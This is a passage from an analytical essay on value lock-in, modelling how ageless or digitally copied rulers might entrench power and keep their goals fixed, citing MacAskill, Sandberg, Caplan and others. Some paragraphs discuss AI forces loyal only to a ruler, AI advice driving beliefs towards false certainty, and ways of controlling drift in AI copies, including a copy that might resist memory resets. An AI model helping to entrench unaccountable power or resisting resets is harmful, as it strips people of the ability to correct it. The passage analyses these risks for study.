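Earlier, the same arithmetic showed that a goal would probably not survive a thousand years if its ruler had a 0.1% chance of abandoning it each year. The yearly risk of a society losing its openness accumulates in the same way. Karnofsky's argument therefore works only if people can reverse a decision to stay open but not a decision to lock in.

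He also points out that if digital people ran society and thought a hundred times faster than humans, they could make a thousand years' worth of such decisions in ten calendar years.

### When the yearly chance changes

The formula assumes that *p* never changes, which is unlikely. *p* might rise. Karnofsky notes that most governments today want to improve people's lives, and that they might become more willing to keep things as they are once little was left to improve. *p* might also fall, for example if societies learned to recognise and stop attempts at lock-in.

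Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out when existential catastrophes such as extinction can be avoided, and the same mathematics applies to other irreversible events, including lock-in. If the yearly risks add up to a finite total *X*, the chance that the event never happens is about *e*^(−*X*). If the total grows without limit, the event is certain to happen eventually. Lock-in is therefore avoidable only if its yearly risk falls fast enough to keep the total finite.

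| Yearly chance of lock-in, starting at 0.1% | Still open after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 37% | 0.005% | Practically 0% |
| Falls to a half after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 and so on | 79% | 63% | 40% |
| Halves every 100 years | 87% | 87% | 87% |

In the middle row, lock-in is certain to happen eventually, but it could take far longer than humans have existed. In the last row, the yearly risks add up to about 0.14, so society has an 87% chance of staying open forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that stopping technological progress at a dangerous stage would keep the risk constant. By the same reasoning, a society that stopped progressing after lock-in became possible but before anyone learned how to prevent it would be in the top row.

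Society might also make a lasting turn towards open reflection. If the yearly chance of this is *r* and the yearly chance of lock-in is *p*, lock-in comes first in roughly *p*/(*p* + *r*) of cases. If *r* is 0.3%, three times *p*, that is about 25% of cases.

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill suggests that such a turn could also come about in small steps. He uses "viatopia" to mean a society on track for a nearly ideal future. The leading country might pause frontier AI development for a month, then extend the pause when it realised it needed more time. Or delegates from every country, given a month to write a constitution for the world after AGI, might instead adopt a temporary one and renegotiate it a year later. One reader replied that people who want faster progress might oppose even a one-month pause if they knew it was meant to grow. A ruler's opponents would have a similar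 reason to resist his first ten years if they expected him to extend that period.

A period of reflection does not count towards *r* if a later government can end it by locking in a creed. Someone would have to protect it from this, perhaps through what Karnofsky calls "true dynamism", in which a society enforces some diversity and even randomness. Under the broad definition of lock-in, such protection could count as locking in openness.

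Locked societies may reopen. If a lock has a constant yearly chance *k* of ending, *Until the stars burn out* puts its expected duration at (1/*k*) − 1 years, which is 999 years when *k* is 0.1%. If society could then be locked again, with a yearly chance *p*, it would spend about *p*/(*p* + *k*) of its time locked in the long run. That is half the time if *k* equals *p*, and 91% if *k* is a tenth of *p*.

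Brian Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* compares reaching stable goals to a golf ball rolling around until it falls into a hole. The ball might never fall in, or something might knock it out again. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that an AI system that rewrites itself a billion times is practically guaranteed to go wrong if each change carries an independent risk of error. At a risk of one in a hundred million per change, the system would have only about a 0.005% chance of making all billion changes without an error. An AI-enforced institution would have to rely on its stored original AI to catch such errors before they spread.

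### Whose goals count

Staying in power step by step does not by itself fix a ruler's goals. Suppose a believer and an atheist are equally likely to win control of the world, so there is a 50% chance that the world will have an official religion in a thousand years. If each would be 90% likely to keep the same views for that long, the believer's victory raises the chance to 90%, and the contest largely settles whether there will be an official religion. If either would be equally likely to be religious or not after a thousand years in power, the chance stays at 50% whoever wins, and the contest settles only which of them will decide.

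The same can happen without a single ruler. MacAskill suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first settlers could keep them indefinitely, whether they bought them at a government auction or were allowed to claim whatever they reached. The officials who chose the method might not have considered long-term power. Tomasik discusses a related argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that someone who owns 1% of the world's wealth might expect to keep 1% of the influence if AI workers adopt their owners' values and most income comes from investments. Tomasik replies that this holds only on average, since investors who back Google do better than those who back Pets.com, and wars destroy some countries' wealth more than others'.

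A ruler's views could also settle without any law holding them in place. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might grow surer of their values over centuries of reflection, with no clear moment of lock-in. If a ruler's yearly chance of abandoning his religion starts at 0.1% and halves every century, he has an 87% chance of never abandoning it, the same as the open society in the table has of staying open. Finnveden and colleagues add that the world's values might stabilise by default if all major technologies had been invented, people no longer died of old age, and anyone could cheaply give AI systems any goal without making them less capable.

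But goals that settle slowly may not be the ones the ruler started with. Tomasik expects so much drift before any eventual lock-in that the final values could be almost completely alien to people today. If a ruler has a 0.5% chance each year of dropping his present goal and a 0.1% chance of locking in whatever goal he then has, he has only about a one-in-six chance of locking in his present goal. Locking in goals step by step is therefore better suited to making a regime permanent than to preserving its founder's aims, unless he fixes them early or rarely changes his mind.

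AI advice could make views settle much faster. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* models a group of people who each learn about an unknown quantity and consult the same AI system, which learns from them. They treat its answers as independent evidence, although the answers partly repeat their own beliefs. Let *n* be the number of people, *λ*₁ how much the AI trusts each of them and *λ*₂ how much they trust the AI, where 1 means trusting a source as much as oneself. Each time beliefs pass from the people to the AI and back, the confidence they carry is multiplied by *nλ*₁*λ*₂. If this product is more than 1, the group becomes certain of something false, however much new evidence arrives.

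The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small language model and had them consult an AI "authority" that got its views from them. On one topic, the simulated people started in two camps and held almost the same view after 200 rounds. In records of real conversations with ChatGPT, the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed lower, though in other cases it rose. A new version may also change who uses ChatGPT and what for, so the drops are only suggestive. The researchers' model concerns beliefs about facts, but locking in a belief could also lock in a goal, as when a ruler wants his religion to be official because he believes it is true.

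If a ruler were the only person consulting an AI system, the threshold for lock-in would be crossed only if the product of their trust in each other, *λ*₁*λ*₂, exceeded 1. He would have to trust the system more than himself, or the system would have to trust him more than itself. If a hundred courtiers consulted the same system, it would be enough for both kinds of trust to exceed 0.1. People may trust a source less when it draws on a larger crowd, which would weaken the feedback loop, and independent fact-checking can weaken it too. The ruler could break the loop altogether by preventing the system from learning from his court.

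## What changes if rulers live indefinitely

However a ruler's goals become fixed, after his death a successor decides whether to keep pursuing them. In extracts published by Econlib (2005) from a book chapter that appeared in 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died. As Finnveden and colleagues summarise it, Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in both communist states.

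Caplan thinks such states need reliable successors in order to last. But while freer countries exist, they have to expose their future leaders to those countries or fall dangerously behind, and the contact may destroy the leaders' faith in the system. He therefore thinks the great technological danger is anything that helps solve this succession problem. A cure for ageing would do so, because a ruler who lived indefinitely would not need a successor.

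### What a ruler's death changes now

A dictator's death rarely ends his regime. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that the regime survived through the following year in 87% of cases (*When dictators die, stability reigns*, 2016). But policies can change after a ruler dies even if the regime survives. Khrushchev, after Stalin's death, and Deng, after Mao's, kept the ruling party in power but changed its policies.

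Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, measured how much a leader's death affects a country's economy. They studied only leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, 57 in all, because a bad economy can cost leaders their office. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after it, and tested whether the change was larger than the country's usual swings.

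Economic growth changed after autocrats died, most strongly where they had ruled without parties or a legislature, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The estimates imply that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. Inflation also shifted after autocrats died, which suggests that their successors changed policy.

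Growth did not rise or fall on average after the 57 leaders' deaths. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died, but other countries did worse after losing a leader. If rulers stopped dying, countries with bad rulers would lose a chance to improve, while those with good rulers would avoid the risk of a worse successor. However, a change in growth does not show that a successor had different goals, since two rulers with the same goals can differ in competence.

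Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) found in *After Putin* that repression usually rises towards the end of a long reign and falls in the five years afterwards, especially if the ruler had concentrated power in his own hands. If a ruler never died, his subjects might never get this relief.

### How much longer rulers would last

Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had made himself immortal, according to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term effects of technology, disagrees. He built a statistical model of how a political leader's risk of losing power depends on age. The risk is high for new dictators, falls as they get rid of competitors, and later rises slowly, partly because of ageing. Removing the effect of ageing added only four years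 to authoritarian rulers' average of about twelve years in power. Most of them lost power to ambitious people around them, and relatively few died of natural causes. Finnveden and colleagues listed the results as forthcoming, but Sandberg seems not to have published them, so other researchers cannot check the model.

The average includes many rulers who fell early. Dictators who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways, according to Good Authority. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that death was the most common way for long-serving dictators in power between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchs, to leave office.

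A simple formula roughly estimates how much longer such rulers would stay in power without ageing. Suppose each cause of losing power has a constant yearly risk, independent of the others. If death accounts for a share *s* of departures, removing death multiplies a ruler's average remaining time in power by 1/(1 − *s*). Sandberg's estimate corresponds to a share of one quarter.

| Dictators who had ruled for at least 20 years | Share who died in office | Increase in average remaining time without death |
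|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 45% |
| Those with highly personal power | 40% | 67% |
| Those with highly personal power, aged 65 or over | 50% | 100% |

These increases may be too small, because some rulers whom officers or protesters removed might have held on if they had been younger.

AI could make ageing matter much more by protecting rulers from the people around them. Sandberg's averages are consistent with a yearly risk of about 6.3% of overthrow and 2.1% of death or incapacity. If AI police and soldiers reduced the risk of overthrow to 0.1%, the average reign would be about 46 years with ageing and 1,000 years without it. Ageing would then be the main limit on a ruler's time in power. The 46-year estimate is probably too high, because the risk of death rises with age.

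Data on mortal rulers also cannot show how many would have held on for a thousand years if they had lived that long. Suppose one ageless ruler in fifty lasted a thousand years and the rest averaged 16. The average would be only about 36 years, but that one ruler would account for more than half of all the years the fifty spent in power.

Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He attributes the rise mainly to longer lives and better methods of keeping power.

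Some rulers would like to live much longer. On 3 September 2025, a microphone picked up a conversation between Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, before a military parade in Beijing. Reuters reported that Putin's interpreter said repeated organ transplants might make people younger and even immortal, and that Xi replied that some people predict lifespans of 150 years this century. The exchange suggests that both men are interested in living longer, though it doesn't show that medicine will make this possible.

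### Heirs and supporters of an ageless ruler

A ruler who does not age has much less reason to fear his successors. He does not have to choose between naming an heir who may depose him and leaving his supporters to worry about who comes next. Robert Mugabe needed a successor because he was ageing, and he lost power in Zimbabwe in 2017, at the age of 93, after the army moved to stop him from installing his wife.

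His supporters would also have less reason to desert him, since an ageless ruler can expect to go on rewarding them for centuries.

People who want to replace a ruler who never ages would gain nothing by waiting. Suppose an officer has a 30% chance of becoming ruler if he waits for the present one to die, and a 20% chance if he attempts a coup. He has good reason to wait, but if the ruler never ages, a coup becomes his only realistic way to take power. Fear of execution may still stop him. Sandberg's estimate probably misses this effect because it is based on rulers whom everyone expected to die eventually. AI soldiers that obeyed only the ruler would make the officer's ambition much less dangerous.

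### The value of staying in power

Living longer also makes security more valuable. Let *r* be the rate at which a ruler discounts future benefits, *h* his yearly risk of overthrow and *m* his yearly risk of natural death. If each year in power is worth the same to him, his position is worth about

1/(*r* + *h* + *m*)

years of power enjoyed today. Suppose he discounts the future at 3% a year and can reduce his risk of overthrow from 5% to 1%.

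| Yearly risk of natural death | Value of power at a 5% risk of overthrow | Value at a 1% risk | Gain from security |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 4% | 8.3 | 12.5 | 4.2 |

The ageless ruler gains three times as much as the mortal ruler from the same improvement in security. He would give up as much as half of what he enjoys each year to get it, compared with at most a third for the mortal ruler. The ageless ruler should therefore be willing to spend more on surveillance, loyal AI forces and anything else that makes him harder to remove.

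This is a reason to entrench power, and the formula doesn't depend on how the ruler uses that power. If anything, it gives him a reason not to bind himself. Suppose a religious law that he cannot repeal would make each year in power worth 10% less to him, because he enjoys being free to change the law. With a 1% risk of overthrow, the law would reduce the value of his position by 2.5 if he never aged, but by only 1.25 if he had a 4% yearly risk of dying. He would bind himself only if he expected something worth more in return.

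He might get it from rivals, because a treaty that reduced his risk of overthrow would be worth more to him than to a mortal ruler. But he might not need enforcers to make his promises believable. Suppose good relations with a neighbour are worth 1 to a ruler in each year he stays in power, and betraying the neighbour would end those relations but gain him 15 at once. At a 1% risk of overthrow, the relationship is worth 25 to the ageless ruler and 12.5 to the mortal one, so only the mortal ruler has a reason to cheat.

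Caring more about the future can also make war more likely. In Fearon's model of preventive war, a declining power that cares more about the future is more worried about the terms it will have to accept later. If war would cost it one period's income, it attacks the rising power when both value the next period at 90% as much as the present one, but keeps the peace when they value it only half as much. Ageless rulers might therefore keep ordinary bargains more reliably but find it harder to tolerate a rising rival. That would give the rival more reason to accept binding limits on its forces.

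### The ruler's distant self

An ageless ruler may have no heirs to worry about, but his own later self could undo his work. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that he abandons his religion. The chance that he does so is 14% within 30 years and 92% within 500. A mortal ruler might reasonably ignore the 14% risk and concentrate on choosing a devout heir, but an ageless ruler who cares about the religion's distant future can hardly ignore the 92% risk. He may come to distrust his later self, as Parfit's young nobleman did.

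How much a ruler worries about what his distant self will believe depends on how heavily he discounts the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit 300 years away counts for about one seven-thousandth as much as the same benefit today. A ruler who discounts everything at this rate would do a great deal for security, because most of its value comes in the first few decades, but he would do almost nothing to control his beliefs three centuries from now. A ruler who discounts his own comforts but cares equally about the survival of his faith in every century would worry much more about his distant self.

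Living longer also gives him more time to use what he learns. Suppose he is 60% sure that his religion is right and could find out for certain by studying it for twenty years. Assume the worst case for waiting, in which he achieves nothing of value during those years. If he expects to rule for another 25 years and cares only about that time, locking in the religion now gives him an average of 15 good years, while waiting gives him only five. If he expects to rule for another 1,000 years, locking it in now gives him an average of 600 good years, while waiting gives him 980. Waiting is better whenever he expects to rule for more than fifty years.

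Mortality also imposes a deadline. A dying ruler who wants to bind his heirs has to decide what to lock in while he can still give orders, even if he is unsure. An ageless ruler can postpone the decision for another century. If he rushes it, he may have thousands of years to regret it, while a mortal ruler would have only the rest of his life.

A longer lifespan can increase both a ruler's fear that his goals will drift and the value of waiting before he locks them in. Which increases more depends partly on his kind of goal. If he wants "this faith forever", mainly the fear increases. If he wants whatever he would endorse after thinking, he has more time to think, but he also has to protect his judgement for longer.

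### Longer biological lives

Medicine could keep a ruler's body alive, or technology might copy his mind into computers. The two would create different problems for him.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AGI might speed up medical research enough to eliminate ageing. The brain may be the hardest organ to protect, because it replaces few of its neurons. If researchers learned to renew the heart and liver first, rulers might live for many more decades with declining minds. Rulers who feared losing their judgement would then have a stronger reason to lock in their main policies early.

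Even a ruler with a healthy brain could die in an accident or be assassinated. Suppose these risks kill one ageless person in 2,000 each year. A ruler facing them would live for 2,000 years on average, but would have about a 39% chance of dying within the first thousand. He would still need to arrange his succession if he cared what happened after his death. He might also die without warning, in a state where nobody alive had ever seen power change hands.

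Even a healthy brain does not guarantee a stable character. Sandberg thinks a human brain may eventually run out of room for memories and start forgetting. A ruler who led a revolution at 30 might remember little of it at 800, and might have forgotten why its aims seemed worth preserving.

An ageless ruler might instead become set in his ways. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances partly because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill wonders whether moral progress also depends on new people growing up without their elders controlling what they believe. Sandberg says that tests of Planck's idea in science have had mixed results, and he sees little sign that societies with older populations have become more rigid. If rulers grow more rigid as they age, the yearly chance that an ageless ruler gives up his goals might keep falling,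 and his goals could become permanent without him ever deciding to lock them in.

### Digital copies

A digital ruler would have no body to age, and backups could protect him from accidents and assassins. He could also be in many places at once. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate his personality closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. The copies would replace generals who might have ambitions of their own, though the copies might have such ambitions too.

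The copies would agree at first, but their experiences would soon differ. One might spend years putting down revolts while another negotiated with priests. If each copy had a 0.1% chance each year of turning against the original goal, about ten out of 10,000 would do so every year. A single dissident in charge of an army could be more dangerous than a disloyal human general, because he would know how the others think.

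Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to limit such drift in AI systems or copies of human minds:

- An institution could often reset those whose work does not depend on long memories.
- Copies with less exposure to a situation could supervise those who need to remember more.
- Large numbers could vote on difficult decisions, so that random changes in a few would not affect the result.

Voting would fail if the same experience changed most of the copies in the same way. A new argument against the official religion that persuaded one copy would probably persuade many others, because they have the same mind. Resetting the copies would protect the goal better, but would also erase what they had learned. A copy of a man who badly wanted to survive might resist losing his memories.

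Whether the copies could cooperate would also depend on what the ruler wanted. If he wanted his religion to prevail, 10,000 copies could share that goal and divide the work. But if he wanted to be the one in charge, each copy would want this for himself. Copies of Stalin, for example, might distrust one another as much as he distrusted his colleagues.

To prevent conflicts among his copies, the ruler might write down a shared goal that no copy could change alone. He could not easily exempt himself, because every copy would remember being the ruler and could claim the same exemption. If only the original could change the goal, the copies might resent obeying someone with no better claim than theirs. If a majority could change it, he would have given up his personal control. A ruler with many copies could therefore hardly bind them to a goal without also binding himself. A biological ruler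 served by ordinary AI systems would not face this problem, since none of those systems would remember being him.

A digital ruler could also store a copy of himself today, give it no power, and consult it every century about how his goals had changed. The copy might object strongly to what he had become, and he could decide whether he agreed. This would let him notice gradual drift while remaining free to change. If he feared he would ignore its advice, he could give it a veto, but that would bind him to the judgement of someone who knew nothing about the intervening centuries.

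### Immortality and stable values

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable. Besides the history of firms and nations, he notes that individual people change their values during their lives, and that computer software can last forever, but its values often change and it deteriorates over time. He sees many good reasons to doubt that advanced AI will keep its values in a separate part of its mind, where learning cannot disturb them, as some writers expect. He adds that immortality does not make anyone dominant, since people used to think that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete with one another constantly.

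His examples are strong evidence that long life does not preserve values by itself, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a ruler tried to preserve their values. Software often changes because people choose to change it, and a ruler could order them to stop. The example of individual people is harder to dismiss, since an ageless ruler would also be a person.

MacAskill answers that a ruler could use future technology to edit his own mind, so he would not have to rely on age to make him consistent. If the technology worked, it would remove the cause of change to which an ageless ruler is most exposed.

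The technology might not be that precise. Finnveden and colleagues note that humans seem to store their values in a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. An engineer who made a ruler permanently certain of his religion might not be able to lock in everything the religion meant to him. Over the centuries, the ruler could remain certain that it was true but change his mind about what it required, as believers do when they reinterpret scripture. To prevent this, the engineer would have to lock in far more of the ruler's mind, and the ruler might then be unable to learn what he needed to stay in power.

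The reply also assumes that the ruler would choose to have his mind edited. A long life gives him more opportunities to do so, and he would need to make a permanent change only once. But if he waits several centuries before making a conviction permanent, it may not be one he held when he took power.
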